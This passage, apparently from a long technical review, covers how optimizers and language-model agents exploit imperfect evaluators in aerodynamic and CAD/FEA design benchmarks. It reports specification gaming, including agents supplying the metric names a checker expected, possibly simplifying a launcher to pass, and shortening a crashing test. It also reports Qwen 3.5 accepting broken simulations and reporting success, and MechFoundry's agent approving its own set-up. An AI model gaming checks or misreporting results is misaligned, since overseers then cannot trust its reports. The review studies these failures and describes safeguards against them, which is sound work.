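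A patch can also block one form of an exploit and leave its cause in place. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a patching loop run for 100 rounds in simulated regulatory settings, during which loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit, so later versions complied with the patch's wording and still worked. The overlap penalty has a similar weakness if the shadow test still misses thin obstacles.

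A more demanding approach is for designers to attack their own evaluator. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, had a language model write answers that were as useless as possible but still scored well on a grading rubric, then revised the rubric before using it for training. A solar team could ask for the worst structure that still scores well. This finds exploits sooner, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. Dai and colleagues stop after two rounds of revision and keep the rubric even if the model can still exploit it.

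An evaluator can be designed to guarantee that some kinds of error only lower the score. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) examines a program that calculates how large an object can pass through a winding corridor. The program keeps only the points of the object that stay clear of the walls throughout each step. Larger steps therefore reduce the certified size, from 1.8179 to 1.7701 in one comparison, so a search gains nothing from a coarse calculation. A solar simulator could similarly count a tile as shaded whenever any panel comes near the line from the tile to the sun. That would make slivers and stacks useless, but it would not fix the problems with floating panels, wind or winter, which come from missing requirements.

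The cavity's 2.9 percent is easier to check. Someone could test the cavity and the cube side by side on a roof, so that both had the same weather, as the MIT group did with up to four small structures.

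## Wings and cars optimized against learned aerodynamic models

Designers of wings and cars often optimize against a surrogate model that has learned from past CFD results. Surrogates are harder to inspect than the Google team's solar simulator, which the team could patch because its faults lay in rules that a person could read. A surrogate is most accurate for shapes like those in its training data, but an optimizer tends to move away from those shapes as it raises the score. Researchers call it surrogate exploitation when the search settles on a design that scores well only because the surrogate is wrong about it.

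### Speed and thin coverage

In WingBench (Yang et al., November 2026), one search can score 4,096 wings with the surrogate in a little over an hour. Running CFD on the same wings, at about 30 core-hours each, would take a 16-core computer about 324 days. *TripOptimizer* (2025), which adjusts whole car bodies against a learned drag predictor, also says engineers turned to surrogates because CFD takes so much computation.

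The drawback is that SuperWing, the dataset behind WingBench, covers few of the possible wings. It has 4,239 wings, but even if each of the 38 numbers that describe a wing could only be high or low, there would be 275 billion combinations. A surrogate learns trends from the wings it has, such as less drag with more sweep, and an optimizer follows those trends beyond the wings that support them. Picking the highest of thousands of scores also favors wings that the surrogate overrates, as calculated earlier. WingBench's surrogate learned only from wings on which CFD had worked, which helps explain why it gives high scores to wings on which CFD fails.

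A modest error in the surrogate's drag prediction can lead the search to select the worse wing. Suppose a wing must produce 20,000 newtons of lift and its true drag is 1,000 newtons, a lift-to-drag ratio of 20. If the surrogate underestimates the drag by 8 percent, it predicts 920 newtons and a ratio of 21.7, nearly 9 percent too high. A second wing has a true drag of 950 newtons and a ratio of 21.1. Even if the surrogate predicts the second wing's drag exactly, the search selects the first, which has 5 percent more drag.

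Something similar happened in one WingBench search, in which a language-model agent designed wings for low lift. The agent's first wing had almost 48 degrees of sweep and a predicted ratio of 20.6, but the software could not build an acceptable mesh around it. The second wing was less swept, with a predicted ratio of 18.3, and CFD gave 16.0. The third had a higher predicted ratio, 19.1, but CFD gave only 15.7.

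### Airfoils at the edge of the surrogate's confidence

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, May 2026) contains 103 aerodynamic design tasks in eight categories of shape: airfoils (wing cross-sections), delta wings, swept wings, blended-wing aircraft, uncrewed combat aircraft, airliners, supersonic transports and passenger cars. It also includes eight optimizers, among them gradient methods, evolutionary algorithms and three programs that use language models. An optimizer's rank on one kind of task barely predicted its rank on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.013, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

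One airfoil task is to maximize the lift-to-drag ratio at a single flight condition, with the airfoil held at an angle of 5 degrees. The surrogate, NeuralFoil, was trained on tens of millions of runs of XFOIL, an airfoil analysis program also used as the reference for checking the results. NeuralFoil returns a confidence value with each prediction. When the optimizer ran without using that value or the other constraints, it found meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700. Fazliani and colleagues therefore penalized any design with a confidence below 0.9.

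With the constraints in place, the best designs from four optimizers all reached a ratio of about 360 after a final refinement. XFOIL gave about 327 for the same designs, 9 percent less. The gap reached 18 percent for some other designs the searches explored. On ordinary airfoils with smooth flow, NeuralFoil's average drag error can be as low as 0.37 percent.

Fazliani and colleagues attribute the larger gap partly to the lift-to-drag ratio, which amplifies errors. The task fixes the airfoil's angle but not its lift, so a design can benefit from errors in both lift and drag. If the surrogate overestimates lift by 4.5 percent and underestimates drag by 4.5 percent, it overestimates the ratio by more than 9 percent. Their other reason is that predictions are least reliable at the edge of the confidence limit. Thin, strongly curved airfoils have higher predicted ratios and lower confidence,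 so the optimizer moves toward that edge.

The goal of a second airfoil task is the lowest average drag at six lift values. NeuralFoil and XFOIL differed by at most 2.67 percent on each optimizer's best design. The difference is probably small because lift is fixed, so only drag errors can improve a design's score, and an error at one lift value affects only part of that score.

The surrogate's errors can affect a constraint as well as the objective. NeuralFoil's predictions of pitching moment, which measures how strongly the air turns the airfoil's nose up or down, were off by 0.003 to 0.005 near the limit. The team tightened the limit from −0.133 to −0.125 during the refinement so that the final airfoils would still meet the original limit in XFOIL.

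All these gaps are between NeuralFoil and XFOIL, the program that produced its training data. XFOIL has its own errors, and NeuralFoil has presumably learned many of them, so the gap between NeuralFoil's predictions and a real airfoil's performance could be larger.

### A car with impossibly little drag

ShapeBench's car task starts from an estate car and lets the optimizer change 20 numbers, such as body length and hood angle, within fixed limits. The surrogate learned from 1,200 simulations in the DrivAerStar dataset, and its average error on estate cars is 2.6 percent. Every optimizer found a car with a very low drag coefficient, about 0.065. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, 2026) reports a computed value of about 0.28 for a representative sedan. The winning bodies were visibly unrealistic, with rear ends that sagged almost to the ground, and 13 of the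 20 numbers had reached their limits.

Part of this result comes from the objective. A drag coefficient is the drag force divided by the air's dynamic pressure and a reference area, which the task fixes at 2.37 square meters. One of the 20 numbers scales the whole car, and the optimizer shrank the car to 80 percent of its original size. That cuts the frontal area to about 64 percent of the original, and the drag falls roughly in proportion, so the coefficient falls by about a third even if the shape is no better. Dividing by the smaller area would still give an implausibly low coefficient of about 0.10, so the surrogate is probably wrong too.

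The agreement among optimizers is not reassuring, because they all searched the same surrogate. The limits on the 20 numbers didn't help much either, because they keep each number within its range but let the optimizer combine many extremes in one car. If the training cars are spread evenly over the ranges, the chance that a given car has all 13 of those numbers in the outermost tenth of their ranges, at the ends the optimizer chose, is one in ten trillion. Fazliani and colleagues tried two tighter sets of limits, and even more of the numbers ended up at their limits. Even if every range were halved, only about one training car in 67 million would have all 13 numbers at least as extreme as the new limits.

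The benchmark has no CFD check for the car task, so it can't determine the true drag of these bodies. DrivAerStar computed its 12,000 simulations with restricted commercial software and distributed only the results.

On the blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings form one continuous surface, the team tried to block an exploit and it moved. When the optimizers minimized total drag, they found a stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio (the span squared divided by the wing area) of about 1. Its predicted drag coefficient was 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. A classical formula gives the least drag that an ordinary wing must have merely because it produces lift:

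minimum drag coefficient from lift = (lift coefficient)² / (π × aspect ratio)

At the task's typical lift coefficient of 0.206, the formula gives 0.013, more than three times the surrogate's prediction for the whole aircraft. The team then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The optimizers moved to a different part of the design space, where the new winning designs had predicted drag coefficients of 0.006 to 0.007. The formula gives 0.0054 at an aspect ratio of 2.5, which leaves almost nothing for friction and other drag.

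### A language model as judge

ShapeBench has a diagnostic suite that examines a finished design without changing its score. A program first runs fixed checks on whether the design is within its limits, its geometry is reasonable and its aerodynamic results are plausible. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then writes a report based on the results of these checks and pictures of the design and its predicted airflow.

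One of the sagging cars passed all six feasibility checks and all four aerodynamic checks. The program accepts any drag coefficient from 0 to 1.5, so the car's drag coefficient of 0.065 did not cause a warning. All three geometry checks produced warnings, one of them because 16 of the 20 numbers were at or near their limits. The language model rated the risk of surrogate exploitation as high and the design's physical credibility as low. It also flagged the drag coefficient as highly suspicious, which the fixed check had failed to do.

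That verdict was useful, but the case was easy. The best airfoil would be much harder to judge because its shape has no obvious flaw, even though the surrogate overestimated its performance by about 10 percent relative to XFOIL. The airflow pictures also come from the surrogate, so they give the judge no independent evidence about drag.

Fazliani and colleagues do not report how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is right, which would require testing it on designs of known quality. Its written verdict on the car includes a confidence of 0.9, but this is not a measured success rate. The model had also helped design the car, so it may miss the same flaws in both roles.

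The judge suggested tighter limits, which did not work when the team tried them, and a CFD run, which the benchmark can't provide for cars. A better suggestion was a minimum ground clearance, which would rule out the sagging rear, but the optimizer might then find another exploit, as it did with the aircraft.

### Simulations that return no score

CFD can correct a surrogate only if the run finishes. Of the 4,009 WingBench requests that returned no score, more than two-thirds failed during meshing.

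| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Valid score | 2,620 |
| Mesh rejected | 557 |
| Meshing stopped without a usable mesh | 2,173 |
| Flow calculation timed out or crashed | 1,251 |
| Other failure | 28 |

Engineers could avoid wings that will fail if they could predict which ones those are. Yang and colleagues trained three standard predictors on 4,544 earlier designs, some of which had failed. They measured the chance that a predictor would rate a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing. The predictors scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the earlier designs. They were less dependable on wings that optimizers had proposed, which are the kind an engineer would need them for. Their scores on those wings ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, depending on the predictor and the task, and none scored above 0.52 on the low-lift task.

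A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is bad, so Yang and colleagues also tested how much the settings matter. They reran the original meshing program, which builds the mesh outward from the wing in layers, on 1,913 wings that had failed at the meshing stage. Only one wing got an acceptable mesh with 81 layers, but 605 did with 129. Nearly a third of the meshing failures therefore depended on the number of layers, though some of those wings might still fail in the flow calculation. Time limits caused 31 percent of the failures in the tests of conventional optimizers, and some of those runs might finish on a faster computer.

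Two of the optimizers in WingBench give an inconclusive failure half the weight of a definite one when they estimate which wings will work. This is a compromise, because an optimizer that treats every failure as proof of a bad wing may avoid good designs, and one that ignores failures may keep proposing wings that nobody can check.

### Staying near the data and penalizing uncertainty

A trust region is a part of the design space in which the engineer considers the surrogate reliable, and the search must stay inside it. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) applies this idea to aircraft whose shape and maneuvers are optimized together. The method requires the surrogate to be reliable only in the flight conditions that each design's maneuvers reach, and it updates this set of conditions as the design changes. Requiring reliability in every flight condition would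 reject good designs because of conditions they never meet. The method can measure reliability with NeuralFoil's confidence value or, for other surrogates, with the disagreement among several models.

ShapeBench's confidence limit works much like a trust region. Together with the other constraints, it brought the predicted ratio down from as much as 700 to about 360, but the true value according to XFOIL was 327. A stricter limit would probably narrow the gap, but it might also exclude better airfoils.

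A softer method is to lower a design's score the further it is from the data. In one WingBench search, the agent's second wing had a predicted ratio of 35.7, but CFD gave 33.2. The agent then added a penalty proportional to the distance from the nearest wing in the dataset, and its next wing reached 33.4 in CFD. That gain was less than 1 percent, and the wing after that was no better. The agent had also based the size of the penalty on only two results.

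A conservative surrogate assumes worse performance where it is less certain. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, used a surrogate that predicts both the average drag of an airfoil and a spread around it. The optimizer then minimizes

average + *w* × spread

where *w* sets the degree of caution. Suppose one airfoil has an average of 100 and a spread of 2, while another has an average of 97 and a spread of 6. With *w* = 1, their scores are 102 and 103, so the optimizer prefers the first, although the second has the lower predicted drag.

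The surrogate makes 16 slightly different predictions for each airfoil to estimate the spread. Yang, Li and colleagues scaled the resulting ranges so that they contained 90 percent of the true values in the training data. The scaled ranges contained 89.5 percent of the true values for airfoils the surrogate had not seen.

They tested the method on three starting airfoils, with five searches of each kind per airfoil, and checked the best designs with CFD. The table gives the average drag reduction in counts (one count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient). The last column gives the result of a single search that used CFD for every evaluation.

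| Starting airfoil | Plain surrogate: predicted | Plain surrogate: CFD | With penalty: predicted | With penalty: CFD | CFD throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.2 | 26.9 | 33.5 |
| A2 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| A3 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

The benefit is clearest on the third airfoil. Both searches predicted a drag reduction of about 92 counts, but the plain search achieved 65 and the cautious one 88. Yang, Li and colleagues report that, on average over the three airfoils, the penalty increased the real drag reduction by a factor of 1.47 and reduced the surrogate's error on the winning design by 39.6 percent.

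This is good evidence for the method, but the surrogate was given more information than usual. Its input for each candidate included one real CFD solution at cruising speed, so it only had to predict the drag at other speeds. A surrogate given only the shape might produce less reliable uncertainty estimates. The results also varied a lot between searches, especially for the first airfoil.

Disagreement between models can be misleading too. In another WingBench search, an agent built its own group of predictors and put off testing one family of wings, partly because its predictors disagreed with the benchmark's surrogate about them. When it finally tested a wing from that family, CFD gave a ratio of 24.89, close to the surrogate's prediction of 24.85 and above the 22.9 predicted by the agent's own models.

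### CFD inside the search

WingBench tested how much an optimizer gains from CFD results during the search. Yang and colleagues ran three versions of one evolutionary algorithm, each with 32 CFD runs. The first version finishes its surrogate search and then tests the 32 best designs. The second also finishes its surrogate search first, but uses each CFD result to choose which of 64 saved designs to test next. The third alternates between eight rounds of surrogate search and one CFD run. After each CFD run, it updates its estimates of the surrogate's error and of the chance that a wing will fail, and uses both estimates when generating new designs. For comparison, a different optimizer used only CFD.

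The table gives the number of searches, out of ten, that ended by recommending a wing with a valid CFD score. The average lift-to-drag ratio of those wings is in parentheses.

| Method | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate search, then CFD | 0 | 4 (33.2) | 5 (32.1) |
| CFD chooses among saved designs | 0 | 4 (33.2) | 5 (32.1) |
| CFD guides new designs | 6 (16.8) | 10 (33.0) | 10 (31.6) |
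| CFD only | 9 (10.6) | 7 (17.0) | 6 (12.8) |

Using CFD to choose among saved designs made almost no difference, probably because the saved designs shared the same faults. Using CFD to guide new designs greatly increased the number of valid wings, and the average ratio fell only slightly. The surrogate still helped, since the optimizer that relied on CFD alone found much worse wings. These success rates are imprecise because each task had only ten searches, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent.

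The third version gives a small bonus to designs it is uncertain about, whereas Yang, Li and colleagues penalize them. The bonus makes sense if the search can run CFD, because testing an uncertain design improves the estimates for later rounds. If the surrogate is fixed, the search can't correct the surrogate's errors, so penalizing uncertainty is safer.

Fan and colleagues reserve CFD for doubtful cases. Their program optimizes a car against the surrogate, then measures how unusual the best design is compared with the training cars. If 40 percent or more of the training cars are at least as unusual, the program accepts the design without another CFD run during the search. Otherwise it runs CFD and accepts the design only if the car has less drag than the original and the surrogate's prediction was within 2.5 percent of the CFD result. If the design fails, the program simulates more cars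 like it, retrains the surrogate and starts the search again.

Before the search begins, the method also uses language and vision models to decide, from design rules and engineering guidelines, which parts of the car may move and how far. The aim is to preserve things like safety clearances and space for components. This addresses missing requirements, which no measure of uncertainty can detect, but it depends on the rules being complete and the models applying them correctly.

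Fan and colleagues report drag reductions of about 4 to 10 percent and confirmed them with CFD on the final designs. These reductions are far more believable than the result of ShapeBench's car task. When they checked the simulation of one sedan with a mesh more than three times as fine, the drag coefficient changed by only 0.29 percent, so mesh error is probably small compared with the gains.

### Wind-tunnel evidence

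The wind-tunnel evidence behind these benchmarks supports the training data more than the optimized designs. According to Fazliani and colleagues, the simulations in DrivAerStar agree with wind-tunnel measurements to within about 1 percent, whereas earlier car datasets typically had errors above 5 percent. The surrogate is therefore unlikely to have learned from badly wrong drag values, but this agreement provides little evidence about the sagging cars, which are unlike anything in the training data.

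Fan and colleagues and Yang, Li and colleagues both used CFD to confirm drag reductions. A 10 percent reduction is large compared with a 1 percent error, and an error that affects the old and new shapes equally would mostly cancel out. But an optimizer that uses CFD can find shapes on which CFD is wrong, just as it can with a surrogate. To test for this, an engineer could build scale models of the original and optimized cars and measure the drag on both in the same wind tunnel.

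## Language-model agents that design parts with CAD and stress analysis

The wing and car optimizers mostly adjusted a fixed list of numbers, such as sweep or hood angle. A language-model agent can write the whole computer-aided design (CAD) program for a part, so it can also add a brace, replace a solid bar with a tube or merge ten pieces into one. But someone still has to decide where the loads act, what the simulation includes and whether the result passes. Four projects from 2026 differed in how much of this they left to the agent.

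### From a written brief to a pass or fail

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hephaestus-CCX, a benchmark of 50 engineering briefs based on sources such as standards, supplier datasheets and student competitions. One brief asks for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle. The main tubes must be 25.4 millimeters across, the stress must not exceed 246.7 megapascals, the frame near the driver's helmet may move at most 25 millimeters, and the frame must not buckle below 1.5 times the rollover load.

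The work then goes in a loop:

1. The agent writes a CAD program in Python and runs it to produce the 3D shape. It also labels the surfaces where the supports and loads belong.
2. A separate control program divides the shape into a mesh, adds the loads from a template written for that brief, and runs CalculiX, a free FEA program.
3. A checker compares the results with the numeric limits in the brief.
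4. The agent receives a report of the failed requirements and revises its program.

The agent never sees the solver's input files or the checker's code. Son and colleagues ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each at two levels of reasoning effort, on all 50 briefs. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement. After one round of feedback, one of the 400 revised designs did, and the average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points.

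In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief and used about 68 minutes of model time on each. Its final designs met 60.5 percent of requirements on average, and 9 of the 50 met all of them. Son and colleagues compare this with 38.8 percent in a shorter run, but that score was measured after one retry. The model's first attempts met only about 16 percent.

Besides extra time, the long run had a planning stage and, from the second attempt, pictures of the design from 21 viewpoints. After the sixth attempt, the reports began to give the size of each failure and the load case responsible, and the score jumped again. This was a single run, with no estimate of how much the result would vary. Models newer than those of May 2026 would probably do better.

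### How nine designs came to pass

Son and colleagues examined the nine passing designs, much as the Google team inspected its winning solar structures. The last column of this table is a judgment based on their descriptions.

| Design | Main change before it passed | Repair, gaming or checker fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Steel column | A slender member became a braced box column | Repair |
| Roll-protection frame | Thinner members replaced a heavy solid | Repair |
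| Tool arm for a farm robot | A hollow beam, with broader surfaces for support and load | Mostly repair |
| Racing roll cage | A lighter tube layout, plus data on the tubes and mounts | Mostly repair |
| Spacecraft panel | A much lighter equivalent material | Depends on its stiffness |
| Projectile launcher | A simple solid body replaced detailed geometry | Unclear |
| Prosthetic leg pylon | The metric names the checker expected, and less mass | Mostly checker fault |
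| Two structures from Japanese briefs | The mass fields the checker expected | Checker fault |

The agent's clearest repair was to the column. The first version was too weak in compression and bending and moved too far, so the agent replaced it with four long members joined by bracing, which carried the load without exceeding the weight limit.

The two Japanese structures had already passed their displacement and buckling checks by wide margins, but they failed because the checker could not find their mass. The agent added the mass computed from the mesh, under the names the checker expected, and both designs passed. Adding the mass wasn't gaming, since the structures already did what the brief asked. But the nine passes overstate how often the feedback led to a better structure. None of the first 400 attempts passed, and some of those may also have been sound designs that failed because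 of a missing label.

The pylon is a harder case because the missing items included toe force, heel force and fatigue life. The fix is harmless if the checker computes those values and the agent only supplies their names, but if the agent can write the values itself, a weak pylon could pass with an invented fatigue life. A safer checker would compute every value from the shape and the solver's output and ignore any number the agent declares.

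The spacecraft panel's first version weighed about 70 kilograms per square meter, as much as a solid aluminum plate 26 millimeters thick. The passing version had the same outline but weighed 4.2 kilograms per square meter, because the agent represented it as a sandwich panel, which has thin skins around a light core. Engineers often simulate a sandwich panel as one uniform material with equivalent properties. This is sound if the stiffness and strength also match a real sandwich panel of that weight. If the agent changed only the density, the simulated panel would be as stiff as solid metal at a seventeenth of the weight, which nobody could build, and pictures of the design would not reveal the problem.

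The launcher's first version had detailed geometry, high stress and parts that the software could not mesh. The agent replaced it with a simpler one-piece body, which reduced the peak stress and the expansion of the barrel. Engineers often remove small details before a stress analysis because they hardly affect the result, but keep the detailed design for manufacture. The agent instead submitted the simplified shape. A solid body is also stiffer than an assembly of moving parts, so removing the moving parts can improve the score. Meeting the stress and displacement limits would not show whether the launcher can still load and fire a projectile, and if it can't, the design gamed its specification.

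The tool arm design has another loophole because the agent labels the surfaces that carry the load. A force of 1,000 newtons exerts a pressure of 10 megapascals when spread over 100 square millimeters, but only 1 megapascal over 1,000 square millimeters. A broader loaded surface therefore lowers the local stress, which is legitimate only if the real tool touches all of it. The arm also became lighter, which a broader loaded surface can't explain, so the hollow beam was probably a real improvement.

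### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave the agent more freedom to change the design and less control over how it was evaluated. The part was a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. The stent starts about 16 millimeters across, shrinks to about 10 when a machine squeezes it onto a balloon, and reaches about 23 when the balloon expands. The expansion bends its zigzag struts at 60 turns called crowns. Magnesium alloys are less ductile than the alloys in permanent stents, so the strain in the crowns largely determines whether the stent is damaged.

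The researchers described the stent using about 1,650 adjustable values, including the width of each crown and small bumps along its edges. GPT-6 Astra could set any of these values and analyze the full results with its own code, but it could not change the simulation. It had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design.

The objective was to lower the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 crowns. Within small tolerances, the redesigned stent also had to stay as wide inside, shorten no more during expansion and use no more metal. The agent lowered the objective by 32 percent within these limits, for $19 in model calls. The 90th percentile does not measure how high the strains are in the six worst crowns, so a search could make those crowns worse to improve the rest. The highest crown strain also fell by 32 percent, so that did not happen here.

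Most of the agent's designs repeated two or three crown shapes around the stent. Those shapes take only 27 to 40 numbers to describe, so the agent was not tuning 1,650 values one at a time. About three quarters of the gain came from its first three designs. Only one model attempted the stent, and it made only one run with the finished system, so nobody knows how much the result would vary.

For comparison, the researchers ran Tosca, an industrial optimizer that reshapes a part by moving the surface points of its mesh. With the same number of simulations, Tosca lowered the objective by 10 percent before the objective stopped improving. Tosca minimized a different quantity, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which kept falling until it was 39 percent below its starting value.

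Strain built up in small patches near the links and supports, which Tosca could not move and which its target left out. The worst element there reached a strain of 0.47, about 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. The simulation also held the stress constant beyond the end of that data, so strain past that point barely raised the calculated stress. Tosca's later designs therefore scored better on its target while the worst part of the stent got worse. This example of specification gaming did not involve a language model.

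The comparison between the agent and Tosca partly reflects how each was set up. Starostina and colleagues used Tosca's standard settings and say that an expert using different settings might well succeed. Tosca also did better when it started from a design the agent had already reworked, ending 20 percent below the original stent.

In a smaller test on a plate with a hole, a model that comes with the software, Tosca exploited a coarse mesh. Its best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on that mesh but 109.4 on a finer one. The hole had developed a sharp step, much like the inside corner of the shelf bracket, that the coarse elements could not resolve. Language-model agents that worked on the coarse mesh also produced designs that looked better than they were, but the difference was smaller.

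### Rules that the designer could not change

Starostina and colleagues fixed the objective, limits and tolerances before the first model call, so nobody could choose a favorable interpretation afterward. A design that failed to build, mesh or solve still used up one simulation and could not win. Two designs counted as different only if their scores differed by more than 0.004, because rebuilding and re-meshing the same stent could change its score by nearly that much.

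They also set every limit as an absolute value rather than a percentage. The original stent is 38.7 millimeters long and shortens by 1.33 millimeters, or 3.4 percent. If a designer lengthens it to 41 millimeters and it still shortens by 1.33 millimeters, the percentage falls to 3.2, but the stent keeps its length no better. The researchers had seen this in early trials, where two of the model's three answers lengthened the stent.

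People also kept control of the simulation. In a separate experiment, the researchers instead described a simple task in words and had six models write the whole study, including the solver input, the objective and the limits. The task was to shape a metal bar to strain as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or reducing the pulling force. The best shape is known to be a uniform bar.

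Five of the models wrote a valid study in 10 of their 11 sessions, and 9 of those 10 found the uniform bar. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one of nine sessions. In five others it never got the first simulation to run. In the remaining three it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. The errors were an elastic material in place of one that deforms permanently, no strain at all, and a pulling force of zero, which meant that a rule against reducing the force could not exclude any design.

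All three false successes came from one model, which is limited evidence for Starostina and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models accept wrong set-ups. The stronger models did well on a bar with a known answer, but a bar is much easier to set up than a stent with contact and permanent deformation. Keeping people in charge of the set-up was sensible because an error there affects every score in the search, and a run can succeed without revealing the error.

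### A check outside the search

The simulation used in the search left out damage to the metal and the squeezing step, called crimping. Dirk Steglich had built a more detailed model of this stent with a colleague, and he used it to simulate crimping and expansion for the original and one of the agent's earlier designs. The agent never saw this model, which took 39 hours to simulate the agent's design.

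| Measure | Agent's design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Objective in the search's own simulation | 25% lower |
| Same percentile of crown strain after full deployment | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown after full deployment | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot | 63% lower |
| Share of metal past the damage threshold | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | About 16% higher |

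This is good evidence that the agent did more than exploit the simpler simulation. The gain in the objective was smaller in the detailed model, though part of the difference may come from that model's use of a different magnesium alloy. If the final design kept the same fraction of its 32 percent gain, it would improve by about 18 percent, but nobody has run that design through the detailed model.

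The check also revealed effects that the objective did not include. The redesigned stent was harder to crimp, and the tips of facing crowns touched when it was fully squeezed. Spreading the strain also pushed more of the metal past the damage threshold, even though the worst spot was much better.

The improved stent would still not be safe in that alloy. Damage is the share of the metal's volume taken up by tiny holes, which begin to merge at 0.3 percent. The worst spot reached that level when the agent's stent had expanded to 16.1 millimeters across, compared with 15.2 for the original, and both had to expand to about 23. The alloy was a severe choice because it had accumulated damage fastest in earlier work. The researchers claim only that the agent's stent improves on a research design, and the result supports that claim.

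### When the agent helps write the test

A test of a machine depends on how the machine works, whereas a stress limit means the same thing for any bracket. For example, testing an alarm clock driven by a falling weight requires raising the weight, while testing a spring-driven one requires winding the spring. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with FunCADBench, which covers 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, locks, clocks and coin sorters. The benchmark simulates motion and contact between rigid parts but does not compute stress inside them.

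Each task has a fixed test template. For a gripper, the template requires two rounds of gripping, holding a load and releasing. The designing agent builds the mechanism, then a second agent connects the template to it by identifying, for example, which part to push and where to measure. An ordinary program runs the test and decides the result. Zhang and colleagues compared this arrangement with simpler ones:

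| What the designing agent received | GPT-6 Astra: tasks passed | Grok 4.6: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Requirements and a simulator, with tests of its own choice | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Fixed templates, with only pass or fail reported | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Fixed templates, with detailed results | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

The best model with detailed feedback, Fable 5.1, passed 32 tasks. Astra's score of zero overstates its failures, because it stopped early with partial results in 43 of the 46 runs. The gap between 8 and 22 is also partly due to agents with the full system being able to revise their designs against the kind of test used in the final evaluation, while the others were tested that way only after they had finished.

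The agents' own tests had gaps. When Astra designed an alarm clock, it tested the timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and the striker separately, but it never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm while the clock ran. In the finished design, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. When Grok's 1.4-second test of a ratchet screwdriver under load crashed numerically, Grok replaced it with a 0.2-second test in which the bit hardly moved. Grok described the shorter test as only a basic check and did not claim that the screwdriver worked.

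The gripper example shows the value of a test the designer can't shorten. Fable's first version passed a short trial that Fable ran itself. In the fixed test, the object tipped over after the first release, and the second grip closed on nothing. After Fable widened the pads and the support and reduced the input force, the second grip held with 14.4 newtons, above the required 10.

Even with fixed templates, the designing agent may request changes to some test conditions. A windshield-wiper mechanism failed its first formal test, and the designing agent blamed the simulated motor, which corrected its speed so forcefully that it kept reversing. The agent asked for the correction to be one fortieth as strong and for the observation time to be 5.5 seconds instead of 4.5. The second agent made both changes, and the wiper passed without any change to its shape.

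That request was probably reasonable, because the motor was part of the test and the required speed, sweep and number of cycles stayed the same. But a gentler motor also allows more variation in speed under load. Zhang and colleagues record the old value, the new value and the reason for each change, so outsiders can disagree with a change. Without that record, a score of 22 out of 46 is hard to interpret, since two designs may have passed under different conditions.

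### When the agent poses the whole problem

MechFoundry, the system in which Luo and colleagues had an agent choose the supports and loads for 50 everyday objects, goes furthest in replacing the user's review with the agent's own. Its workflow has six points at which a user would normally approve the shape, size, supports, loads, materials and solver settings, but the agent gives these approvals itself. It also looks at pictures of the result, compares the numbers with rough estimates for a simple beam, and decides whether it has analyzed the case described in its instruction.

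A script checks some of these choices. For instance, it checks whether the supports leave the object free to tip over, and it warns the agent if the predicted stress reaches 90 percent of the material's strength. The agent may then change the load, the size or the cross-section, or leave the case unchanged. In a bar under tension, halving the assumed load halves the calculated stress, and so does doubling the bar's cross-sectional area. The script can't determine which correction is right without information about how heavily people load the real object.

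The system is fast, averaging 6.5 minutes per object at a cost of $1.30 with the strongest of the three operating models. Luo and colleagues solved 47 of the cases again with conventional meshes and found a typical difference in displacement of about 5 percent. There is no comparable check on the choices made before the calculation, such as where to apply the load, so the system can produce a very accurate solution for a bench loaded in the wrong place.

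The language-model reviewers were stricter about those choices. With the same model, both panels gave high grades to the materials of only 19 of the 50 objects and to the shape of only 15. One panel used a model from the same family as the agent, so its grades are weaker evidence of independent approval. Luo and colleagues say a proper evaluation would first need to define what counts as a sound simulation of an everyday object.

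### What a separate examiner adds

The four projects divide the work as follows.

| Project | Who sets the loads or test conditions | What the designing agent can influence | Who decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent study | Researchers | Only the design | A fixed program |
| Hephaestus-CCX | Researchers | Which surfaces carry the loads, and some data fields | A fixed program |
| FunCADBench | Researchers write templates; a second agent fits them to the design | Some test conditions, on request | A fixed program |
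| MechFoundry | The agent | Nearly everything | The agent; model reviewers grade it later |

An examiner is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the designer. Suppose the designer overlooks a given requirement with probability *p*, the examiner overlooks it with the same probability, and *r* is the correlation between the two oversights. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

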